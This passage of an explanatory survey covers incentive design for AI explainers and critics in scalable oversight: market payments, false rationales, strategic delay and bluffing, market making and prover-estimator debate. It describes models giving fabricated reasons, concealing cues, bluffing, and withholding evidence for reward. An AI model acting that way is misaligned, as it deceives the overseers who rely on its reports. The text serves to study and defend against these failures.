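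A second difficulty is that the theorem requires the multiplier to cover the cost of writing only on average, over all the beliefs an explainer might hold, but the explainer decides whether to write after it has formed its belief. If the forecast is 0.70 and the explainer believes the probability is 0.71, it expects to improve the log score by only 0.0002. Even a multiplier of 6 wouldn't make that worth a cost of 0.1, so the explainer does better by staying silent. The proof doesn't deal with this case. The team would lose reports from explainers that had found strong evidence on both sides that happened to cancel out, and that evidence could be useful to whoever came next.

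This scheme also has bad equilibria. If the supervisor treats every report as noise, its belief never changes, so explainers cannot earn anything and have no reason to write.

### Honest beliefs, false reasons

In the equilibrium that Srinivasan and colleagues prove, explainers have a strict incentive to report their beliefs honestly but only a weak incentive to give true rationales. If an explainer misstates its probability, it moves the supervisor's forecast away from its own belief and so lowers its expected payment. The supervisor also ignores reports whose rationale doesn't fit the probability. But a false rationale that fits doesn't lower the explainer's expected payment, because the supervisor can't distinguish it from a true one that would justify the same number.

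Suppose A's probability is 0.8 because the function passed a long run of random tests, but A writes that it traced the loop index by hand. The supervisor moves to 0.8, and A earns the same payment as it would have for telling the truth. B then does trace the loop index and finds evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. Because B has read A's report, it assumes the forecast already includes this evidence and leaves it at 0.8. Had A told the truth, B would have raised the forecast to 0.94. On average, the supervisor's score at that step is 0.081 lower, and B loses the payment it would have earned, while A's payment is unaffected. The team may also cancel its own check of the loop because it thinks A has done one.

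The paper assumes that a false rationale takes as much effort as a true one. For a language model, inventing a tidy reason may well be easier than reconstructing what led to its answer, and even a slight difference in effort would make an otherwise indifferent model prefer the false reason. Models also give false reasons when no payment is involved. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to answer questions and did not mention those cues in their stated reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns of the same problem in forecasting, and trains simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate whether a forecast is right without relying on what the model writes.

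Even the strict guarantee for beliefs holds only if the supervisor adopts the number it receives. The explainer is rewarded for bringing the supervisor's forecast to the explainer's own belief, even if it must misreport that belief to do so. If a cautious supervisor at 0.5 moves only halfway toward any reported number, an explainer that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.9, which brings the supervisor to 0.7.

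The same goes for reasons when the supervisor judges the text for itself. Suppose an explainer assigns a probability of 0.95 because of an analysis that the supervisor can barely follow. The true explanation would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, for an expected payment of 0.16 times the multiplier. A simple, false explanation that moved it to 0.95 would earn 0.49 times the multiplier, about three times as much, so the explainer is no longer indifferent. This matters most on questions too hard for the supervisor, where a team most needs explainers. The scheme still has one advantage over a reward for persuasion, because an explainer that assigns 0.7 expects to earn less by moving the supervisor to 0.99 than to 0.7.

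### Paying on later scores

To fix this, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the principal also pay each explainer according to the supervisor's later scores, suitably scaled. A's false claim about the loop would then reduce A's payment, because it led B to discard good evidence and made the later forecast worse. They discuss this idea in one paragraph and do not prove that it makes honest rationales strictly best.

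Basing A's bonus on the supervisor's score after later reports would help in some cases, but the incentive is indirect. If the bonus is k times the supervisor's score after B's report, lying costs A about 0.081k when A is sure that B will trace the loop. If A thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of that, the expected cost is about 0.008k. If nobody else is likely to examine anything that A has lied about, the lie costs nothing, and there are no later scores to affect the last explainer's bonus. A larger k would strengthen the incentive, but it would also amplify the noise that later explainers' reports add to A's bonus. The principal would also pay several explainers for the same later improvement.

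*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) cites a more general limit on sharing credit for a joint forecast, which applies to markets where several sellers supply forecasts. Under its assumptions, if a payment rule is truthful and never pays one seller more because another's score improved, each seller's payment must separate into terms that each depend on only one seller's score. A payment for what a forecast adds to the combination doesn't separate in this way, so it can't have both properties. The repair deliberately gives up the second, since A is supposed to earn more when B does well. It could still be truthful, but that would need to be proved.

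The team also cannot rely on later explainers to expose false reasons. Suppose C discovers that A never traced the loop, but C has its own evidence that 0.8 is about right. Reporting A's false reason would take C effort, and the basic payment would give C nothing for it, because the forecast should stay where it is.

### Tests so far

*Tell Me Why* is a work of theory. It contains no experiment, and its conclusion names experimental validation as a next step.

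Training methods for language models use rewards of much the same form. In *OPOD* (2026), part of the reward is the log-probability that a reader model gives to the right answer after seeing the student model's reasoning, minus the log-probability it gives without the reasoning. This difference is a logarithmic market payment, with the reader model as the supervisor. The student can earn it even when its own final answer is wrong, if its reasoning makes the reader give the right answer a higher probability.

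Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained an explainer with 7 billion parameters on a similar reward. The explainer saw both a problem and its solution and wrote an explanation, and its reward rose with the log-probability that a student model then gave to the solution. Because the explainer could raise this reward by repeating the solution, they added a penalty for text that the student model would have given a low probability when shown only the question. Students of the same size that trained on 17,000 of these explanations averaged 49.5% on three mathematics and science tests, against 46.6% for students trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. So rewarding an explainer for a reader's improvement can produce useful explanations, but this doesn't show that they are honest. This explainer had the solution from the start, so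 its explanation can't be how it reached the answer.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the closest test of the premise that forecasters gain from reading each other's reasons, though without payments. They had groups of three language models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They measured log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

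| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the first change, an improvement of about 4%, is statistically significant. The lack of gain among copies of one model fits the theory, in which reasons do not help when everyone has the same information. But the extra information that Schneider and Schramm supplied did not significantly improve even the independent forecasts, so they could hardly test whether reasons help models pool it. They also did not run a group that saw only the others' forecasts, which would have separated the effect of the reasons from that of the forecasts.

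Models may also overlap in ways that rationales can't reveal. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents traded in a logarithmic market and tended to fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones. Two explainers that share a test result can each mention it, which lets a reader count it once, but neither is likely to detect a blind spot they share from similar training, so even perfectly honest rationales would leave it out.

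## When explainers gain by waiting or misleading

Under a market payment, an explainer that can choose when to report, or report more than once, has to consider how each report affects its later earnings. If it shares its knowledge now, others may use it to earn a payment the explainer could have earned itself.

### Two halves of an answer

Suppose the function stays inside its buffer only if exactly one of two modules subtracts 1 from an index. If neither does, the last write goes past the end, and if both do, the first write goes before the start. Explainer A has read one module and explainer B the other. Each module was equally likely to subtract or not, so the forecast starts at 0.5.

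The explainer who speaks first earns nothing. Suppose A has found that its module subtracts. The claim also depends on B's module, and A has no idea which way that will turn out, so A's belief stays at 0.5 and it has no reason to move the forecast. Once A writes "my module subtracts", B knows the answer, moves the forecast to 1 or 0, and earns ln 2, or 0.693, under the log score. Each explainer would therefore rather go second, so both wait. If neither speaks, the forecast stays at 0.5 on a question they could have settled together.

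B needs A's words here, because A would report 0.5 whatever it had found. If the market passed on only numbers, even honest explainers would never reach the answer. Numbers are enough if the odds are uneven. For example, if each module subtracts with probability 0.6, A's honest forecast is 0.4 or 0.6 depending on what it found, so B can infer A's finding from the forecast.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information complements if each is worth more once the others are known, and substitutes if each is worth less. They measure worth by the improvement in expected score, so the same pieces can be substitutes under one scoring rule but not another.

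### Two readings of one fact

Now suppose that A and B each run a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first to report moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 and expects to earn 0.193. The second expects to earn only 0.126, because its test often repeats what the first one showed. The tests are substitutes, so both explainers want to go first.

| What the two explainers know | Score | First expects | Second expects |
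| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One module each, even odds | Log | 0 | 0.693 |
| One module each, 60% likely to subtract | Log | 0.019 | 0.673 |
| One 80% test each, even odds | Log | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| One 90% test each, 1% chance of overflow | Log | 0.0172 | 0.0153 |
| The same tests and chance of overflow | Brier | 0.0007 | 0.0029 |

The last two rows differ only in the scoring rule, yet under Brier the second speaker's expected reward is over four times the first's. One warning raises the probability of an overflow from 1% to about 8%, which the Brier score barely rewards. A second warning raises it to 45%. Brier may be a reasonable default for a single report, but for rare disasters it can give explainers a reason to wait.

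Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, finds a similar contrast when forecasters predict a quantity, such as a company's earnings, from normally or lognormally distributed signals. Forecasters who report repeatedly stay honest and prompt under the log score as long as their errors are not too closely correlated, but never under the Brier score.

Two readings of the same fact can also be complements. In one of Ban's examples, every reading is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so two different readings average to the exact answer. An expert gets a reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday. If the expert stays silent, it has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer on Tuesday.

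### A profitable bluff

An explainer with two turns may mislead instead of just staying silent. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) analyze a two-coin game that is easy to restate in terms of code. Suppose the claim holds only if two safeguards both work, and each works with probability one half. A has checked the first safeguard and B the second. The forecast starts at 0.25, and they take turns in the order A, B, A.

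If A finds that its safeguard is broken, it knows the claim is false. If it honestly moves the forecast to 0, it earns ln(1/0.75), or 0.288, and there is nothing left to earn. If it bluffs, it raises the forecast to 0.5, as though its safeguard worked, and loses 0.405. If B's safeguard is also broken, B moves the forecast to 0 and A is left with its loss. If B's safeguard works, B raises the forecast further, and A then earns a higher score by moving it to 0.

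The further B goes, the higher A's average score from bluffing. If B allows for some bluffing and stops at 0.75, A gains 1.386 half the time, so its average after the initial loss is 0.288, the same as for honesty. If B is more trusting and goes to 0.9, the bluff averages 0.746. Chen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium at 0.75 when A's only first-turn options are honesty and pretending that its safeguard works. In this equilibrium, A bluffs one time in three when its safeguard is broken.

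The final forecast is still correct, because A has a strong incentive to correct it on its last turn. But a judge who acts after B's turn and before A's correction will have a forecast of 0.75 for a claim that A knows is false.

The same trick fails with the two 80% tests. If A believes 0.8, reports 0.2 and corrects the forecast after B has reported, it loses 0.079 on average even if B trusts it completely, whereas it gains 0.193 by reporting honestly.

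### When honesty survives

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how A and B split their total payment. Everyone reports honestly on their last turn, so the final forecast reflects everything that A and B know. Their expected total payment is therefore fixed, and A can gain only by reducing B's share, which is the value of what B adds to what A has already revealed. With the two tests, an honest report from A reduces that value by making B's result more predictable. With the two modules, an honest report increases it, because B's knowledge becomes more valuable once B knows about A's module.

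They prove two main results for the log score. If the explainers' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, as with the two tests, honest reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium for any finite number of turns. This requires that every signal changes its owner's belief and that different signals lead to different beliefs. The second result covers signals that are independent before the truth is known, so that A's finding doesn't help predict B's. If each signal always affects the final probability and at least one explainer reports more than once, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the market also has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of reports.

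Many sets of evidence fit neither condition. Chen and Waggoner give a more general answer for any strictly proper rule. Their result assumes that different combinations of signals always lead to different forecasts, which rules out the modules with even odds. If the signals are strict, strong substitutes under the rule, explainers reveal everything early in every equilibrium. If the signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of turns in which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is prompt and honest. If they are strict, strong complements, explainers delay as long as they can in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

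"Strong" means that B's information loses value as A reveals more of its own, even if A reveals only part of it or blurs it. This condition matters because an explainer can report some of what it knows and withhold the rest. If A and B have both seen the same test result and each has also read one module, A has reason to report the test result at once and say nothing about its module.

A designer can't always solve this by choosing another scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to design a rule that would make a given set of signals substitutes, and their results were largely negative. Ban notes that researchers have settled few concrete cases. Explanations may be especially prone to delay, because the steps of an argument are complements when every step is necessary.

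In 2012, the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that a weaker property holds for a broad class of bets, namely that strategic traders' information eventually reaches the price. The claim about the two modules with even odds falls outside that class because neither explainer's knowledge alone moves the forecast.

### Buying truth from a liar

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposes a different payment for an informant who has plenty of evidence on a yes-or-no question but can't be trusted. The buyer can check that each item is genuine, but the informant chooses which items to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Under Grace's proposal, the informant is paid each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. The most profitable sequence of evidence must then leave the buyer with the right answer, because if the remaining evidence would change the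 buyer's mind, showing it would earn the informant one more payment.

The buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence but never admitting to a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace proposes tying the buyer's stated answer to a commitment, such as a bet or an action the buyer must take if the period ends there.

According to Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano judged this proposal untenable because an informant that plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces to earn more. Whether splitting earns more depends on exactly how the payment is calculated.

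Under Grace's payment, small pieces of evidence that all point the same way earn nothing extra, because the buyer's answer changes only once. The informant profits by alternating supporting and opposing evidence. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 2 against the claim, and the informant has three items that each triple the odds and two that each divide them by three. Showing the supporting items first changes the buyer's answer once, while alternating changes it five times. The buyer ends at odds of 3 to 2 in favor either way, but pays five times as much when the items alternate.

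Splitting information directly raises the explainer's fee if the fee depends on how far each item moves the buyer's estimate. In an example from the comments on Hubinger's post, a judge estimates how many of a large number of coins came up heads by counting the heads seen so far and adding half of the unseen coins. If 53 of 100 coins are heads, revealing them all at once moves the estimate by 3, from 50 to 53, while revealing them one at a time moves it by 0.5 per coin, for a total of 50.

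A market payment avoids both problems when one explainer makes all the moves in succession. The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the explainer earns the same total from small steps or detours as from a single move. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't apply to a lone explainer paid this way, but an explainer can still gain by withholding information when others report between its moves.

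The rising multipliers that Srinivasan and colleagues use are safe as long as each explainer reports once, but with repeated turns the steps no longer cancel out. Suppose one explainer has two turns, with multipliers of 1 and 5, and the supervisor adopts every number it reports. If the explainer believes 0.9, it expects to earn 1.84 by leaving the forecast at 0.5 on its first turn and reporting honestly on its second. If it instead reports 0.1 first, it expects to lose 1.39 on that turn and earn 8.79 by correcting the forecast on the next, a net gain of 7.40. A team that allows repeated turns should therefore keep each explainer's multiplier constant.

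### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give each explainer one turn, in an order the team sets. This restores the original guarantee, but an explainer that learns something later, or that could answer a critic, can't report again. Ban describes a less strict version that allows several reports and pays each explainer only the lowest of its scores. A second report can only reduce an explainer's expected payment, so explainers still don't report new information. They also still choose when to make their one report.

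A random order stops explainers from competing for the better turn, but doesn't make the turns equally valuable. In the modules example, the explainer that goes first expects to earn nothing, so it has no reason to write down the finding the other one needs.

If all the explainers report simultaneously, none can wait for the others or mislead them. But the team then has to score each report separately against the opening forecast, which costs more, and it loses the benefit of explainers building on each other's reasons. The two modules, for example, would both honestly report 0.5 and earn nothing.

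Ban's group prediction rewards every explainer with the score of the final forecast. It is the only remedy here that gives the first speaker in the modules example a positive reason to reveal its finding. However, explainers have no reason to hurry, and those that contribute nothing receive the same reward as those that do the work.

Another approach is to make later reports less profitable. In *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010), the market does this by multiplying each payment by a factor that shrinks over time. For two traders with independent signals, the forecast's expected error then falls exponentially with the number of reports, apart from degenerate cases, though some bluffing may continue. Two of the paper's researchers, Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami, had earlier proposed charging for later trades, according to the University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction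 markets, study shows*.

Ban instead weights each forecast's score by when the forecaster made it, and then takes the difference between scores. Under mild conditions, a steep enough weighting makes it best for a forecaster to report promptly and honestly if the others are honest. This doesn't hold when one signal and the outcome together determine the other signal, as they do with the two modules. A plain discount also works poorly there. Even with the 60% odds, it would have to cut the second speaker's payment by 97% for going first to pay as well, and later explainers would then have little reason to do any work.

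The last option is to use myopic agents, which maximize the reward for the present step and ignore later rewards. Hubinger's proposal relies on such agents. A myopic explainer has no reason to withhold evidence for a later reward, but the team has to verify that its explainers are myopic. Myopia also rules out some useful incentives, such as the bonus for later scores that Srinivasan and colleagues suggested to discourage false reasons.

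### Signs of delay in a transcript

Bluffing distorts early forecasts. In the equilibrium with the two safeguards, claims to which A first gives a probability of 0.5 are true only three times in eight. The team can detect this by scoring each explainer's first forecasts separately from its final ones. A successful bluff also produces a reversal, such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0. One reversal is weak evidence of bluffing, since an honest explainer may change its mind after reading B's evidence. But if an explainer's second move tends to undo its first across many claims, its first reports were probably not honest.

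An explainer that releases its evidence in small pieces produces repeated forecast moves in the same direction. An honest forecaster's last move should not predict its next one, because its forecast already reflects everything it knows. Slow drift can also have causes other than payments. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, describes people who revise their stated beliefs too slowly because a large revision would damage their credibility. A team that treated large revisions as a sign of dishonesty would encourage this.

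Silence is harder to detect from forecasts alone. In the modules example, a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated while both explainers withhold the answer. The team would need a record of when each explainer obtained its evidence, such as a log showing that A opened the module at the start but mentioned it only on its last turn. It could also rerun the explainer on the same evidence with only one turn and compare the reports. A debater may also stall to avoid losing, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), so a late or empty turn may mean that it has no good argument left.

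## Paying critics to attack a forecast

A critic may find a flaw in an argument without having a better forecast to offer, so rewards for improving the forecast are poorly suited to it. Market making instead rewards a critic for moving a prediction in either direction. Prover-estimator debate reverses the roles, so the critic states probabilities and the explainer earns rewards by betting against them.

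### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a setup with two models and a judge. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the judge will believe at the end. The other, the adversary, is the critic.

1. The predictor reads the question and all the arguments so far, and states a probability p_t that the judge will finally say yes.
2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor, adds an argument.
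3. They repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability p*.

For each step t, the two models receive these losses:

predictor: −p* ln p_t − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t)

adversary: −|p_t − p_{t+1}|

For the last argument, either p* or one extra prediction serves as p_{t+1}.

The predictor's loss is the log score with its sign reversed, except that the outcome can be a fraction such as 0.75. It is still strictly proper, so the predictor does best by reporting its expected value for the judge's final belief. The loss therefore rewards honesty about the judge's opinion, which may differ from the truth about the code. The adversary reports no belief and earns the distance between two successive predictions.

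Suppose an untrained predictor starts at 0.8 on the claim that the function is safe. The adversary argues that an empty input breaks it, and the predictor drops to 0.2, so the adversary earns 0.6. The adversary then points to the line that rejects empty inputs, and the predictor rises to 0.75, which earns the adversary 0.55 more. The judge reads both arguments and settles on 0.75. The predictor's losses for its three predictions are 0.570, 1.263 and 0.562, so training mainly changes the second prediction. After the empty-input argument, the predictor should account for the likely reply and predict 0.75. Once all three predictions are 0.75, neither argument earns the adversary anything.

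Hubinger arrived at this design by imagining a trader who can change the probability of the event being traded. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.60 and the trader has $1. If the trader can lower the probability to 0.2, it should first buy 2.5 "no" shares at $0.40 each, which will then be worth $2, for a profit of $1. If it can raise the probability to 0.9, it should first buy "yes" shares, for a profit of $0.50. In general, moving the probability from p to q earns (q − p)/p per dollar if q is higher than p, and (p − q)/(1 − p) if q is lower. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would move the probability far. In market making, the actions are arguments and the probability is the judge's belief, so a stable prediction estimates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that matters.

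After training, the team would deploy the predictor and discard the adversary. For questions without a yes-or-no answer, the predictor would output a probability distribution over the answers the judge might write. Hubinger expects the result to resemble the outcome of a debate that takes into account every persuasive position instead of only two.

The adversary gains from a false argument only if the predictor expects the judge to keep believing it. To make lies easier to expose, Hubinger suggests attaching to each argument a frozen copy of the adversary that wrote it. On a later turn, the adversary can question that copy or inspect its internal workings, and is rewarded if exposing the lie moves the prediction. As with rewards for explainers, the adversary gets nothing for exposing a false reason if the forecast was right anyway.

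### Why the adversary must be myopic

The adversary is rewarded for how far the forecast moves, so it could increase its reward over several steps by splitting or alternating its evidence. Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic. He considers this an advantage over debate. Debaters have to plan within a debate but should not plan across debates, so an inspector would need to work out how far ahead they plan. In market making, the inspector only needs to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all. Hubinger would use the predictor to help with this inspection.

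A commenter on the post doubted that training would produce the right kind of myopia. In the example where the judge estimates how many coins came up heads, the adversary earns nothing if the predictor states the correct number immediately. But if the adversary sometimes reveals a randomly chosen coin and sometimes stays silent, the predictor can't anticipate what the judge will see, and the adversary earns a little at every step. Hubinger replied that such an adversary would be accounting for how its own habits had shaped the predictor, which he would not call myopic. When the commenter asked how to train a model to be myopic in that sense, Hubinger suggested inspecting models with transparency tools during training, but said it was still unknown whether that would work.

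### Other objections to market making

The judge may settle on a wrong view. One commenter described an adversary whose first message persuades the judge to take an extreme view and read nothing further. All later predictions would then agree, so the process would appear to have converged. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may be more convincing than true ones, even to a judge who has seen all the replies.

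The predictions may also fail to settle if the adversary can answer every conclusion with something that shifts the judge's view. For example, the adversary could say that it drew two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimates that all 100 add up to 2,500, when in fact it picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger answered that a later argument could undo the effect of the false one, but the commenter pointed out that the later argument would have to fit within the length limit.

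Some questions take people far longer to settle than any question in the training data. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. A predictor trained on a fixed number of rounds would report whatever that person thought after the last round.

The most technical objection is that market making gives the judge too much to check. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can only add two at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the totals of the two halves. The judge checks that the halves add up, and the other side says which half is wrong. After ten steps they reach a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list, so the arguments must cover all 1,023 additions. In complexity theory, debate corresponds to PSPACE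 and market making to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a judge can check quickly once someone writes them out.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the judge needs to check only one addition. The commenter objected that this works only if each argument relies on answers to smaller questions. Otherwise, the adversary could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and then justify that answer by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Outside arithmetic, it usually isn't obvious which question is smaller.

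### An experiment with prompted models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested the procedure on sixteen language models with five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model played both roles. It gave an answer with a probability, wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and then answered again. The process stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points, for each family of models.

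| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on every set, while the two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five.

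These results don't test the incentive. The researchers told the models what to aim for but didn't reward or train them for doing it, so misleading arguments brought no reward. There was also no separate judge whose belief the predictor had to forecast. The comparison is with the model's own first answer, so some of the gain may come just from answering again. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 as stable even though the answer has changed from no to yes. Gho and colleagues say they did not study deceptive arguments.

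### Flaws that nobody can find

The debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers works because the critic can add up each half and see which total is wrong. On harder questions, a critic may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest explainer says that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. When the critic disputes one interval, the explainer divides it into smaller intervals, and the process repeats. Both can run a standard test that quickly shows x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. To pick the right interval, the critic would have to factor x, which is so hard that much of cryptography relies on nobody being able to do it. If there are ten subclaims in each round and one of them is false, a critic that guesses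 in each of three rounds finds the false step in one debate out of 1,000.

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters. Such arguments are now called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. An example from software is a huge, tangled function that everyone believes has a bug somewhere. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the explainer write out the whole argument in advance, but this loses the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

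### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), the critic, called the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each subclaim instead of finding the flaw. The explainer, called the prover, then looks for a probability that is wrong.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for deriving the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true". The debate has d rounds of splitting, numbered downward from d to 1, and then a final check. The stake in round k is 1/ρ^k, so it grows by a factor of ρ each round. Here ρ is a limit, explained below, on how fragile an argument may be.

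1. To open, the prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states a probability p for yes. A trusted random draw comes out yes with probability p, and the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. In round k, the prover says whether p is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0), and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is.
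4. A random draw from those probabilities gives an answer to every subclaim, and the agreed rule turns these into a result of 1 or 0.
5. The estimator pays the prover direction × (result − p) / ρ^k, or receives money if this is negative.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim to continue with. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p.
7. After round 1, the prover states a direction for the last subclaim and the judge answers it. The same formula applies, with the judge's answer as the result and a stake of 1.

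Only the last bet involves the judge. The results of the earlier bets come from the estimator's own probabilities, so those bets test whether its new probabilities agree with its old one.

### How the bet differs from a proper score

If the result is 1 with probability b, the prover's average payment, excluding the stake, is direction × (b − p). This is zero when the estimator's probability p is right, whichever direction the prover chooses. The table shows the average payment when the true probability is 0.7.

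| Estimator's probability | Prover says too low | Prover says about right | Prover says too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The payment is a proper scoring rule for a prover that cares only about this bet. If the prover chooses the direction honestly, its expected payment is the distance between its belief and p. Graphed against its belief, this expected payment is a V with its tip at p. Like the V-shaped rule that rewards effort, the payment isn't strictly proper.

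For the estimator, the payment is not a proper score. If the prover always said "too low", the estimator would receive p minus the result, and would do best to report 1 whatever it believed. It has a reason to be honest only because the prover sees the number before choosing a direction, but honesty still isn't a dominant strategy. Suppose the estimator believes 0.7 and knows that the prover believes 0.5. If it reports 0.51, the prover will say "too high", and the estimator expects to gain 0.19. If it reports 0.7, it expects exactly zero either way. Honesty protects the estimator from an expected loss but doesn't always maximize its expected payment, whereas under a Brier score it always would.

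### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose the function is unsafe, but the prover says it is safe and splits that claim into ten subclaims, one for each path through the code. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to guess which one it is.

Here, the estimator first assigns a probability of 0 that the function is safe, so the prover earns nothing for its answer. The estimator then reports that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every random draw contains one false subclaim, so the rule "all must be true" always gives 0. This matches the initial probability, so the first bet pays nothing.

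The prover now chooses a subclaim that the estimator has given a probability of 0.9. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so the prover can't profit from a flaw it can't find. If the debate continues for another round, the prover can split the chosen subclaim into ten more, and the estimator gives each of them 0.99. If each split produces q subclaims, the probability that a given subclaim is flawed is 1/q after the first split and 1/q² after the second.

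The estimator has to give probabilities for whole combinations of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. If it treated the subclaims as independent, each with a probability of 0.9, all ten would be true in 35% of draws. That would contradict its opening probability of 0, and a prover that had said "too low" would profit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this reasoning to any dishonest strategy. The estimator's probabilities don't have to be correct, as long as the prover can't tell, on average over many questions, answers drawn from them apart from the true answers. The existence proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers and adjusts them whenever the prover has a way to tell the difference. A limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows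 that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one. The size also grows as q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The exponential part is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest prover needs protection too, because an estimator could attack a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask for arguments that are ρ-stable. This means that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined result is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

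Suppose the claim is that most of 600 studies support a drug, and 400 do. The claim fails only if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong. An estimator can reverse the result every time, while casting as little doubt as possible on any one study, by picking 100 of the 400 at random to be wrong. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 1/4 and the result is wrong with probability 1, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all q of its steps has ρ = q, because making one random step wrong is enough to defeat it.

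In a debate with one round of splitting and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16, then 1/4, then 1. The claim about the drug is true, and the prover says so. If the estimator honestly opens with a probability of 1, the prover earns 1/16 and the later bets pay nothing.

If the estimator lies and opens with 0, the prover loses the 1/16 and says "too low". The estimator must now give probabilities for the studies. Suppose it is wrong by at most ε about each of them. By stability, the result is 0 with probability at most 4ε, so the prover earns at least (1/4)(1 − 4ε), or 1/4 − ε. The prover then continues with the study the estimator is most wrong about, and earns ε when the judge checks it. The total is at least 1/4, four times what the prover would have earned from an honest estimator. The lie therefore costs the estimator money, however small its error on each study. In longer debates, the stakes rise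 by a factor of ρ each round so that errors cancel in the same way from one round to the next.

For software, a stable argument might consist of many tests that overlap, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

### What the two theorems say

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable at each step. This holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

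Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that keeps the prover's average payment at or below the fraction of questions it answers correctly divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Soundness doesn't require stability, so fragile arguments don't help a dishonest prover. But if a true claim has only fragile arguments, the prover isn't guaranteed any payment for the right answer.

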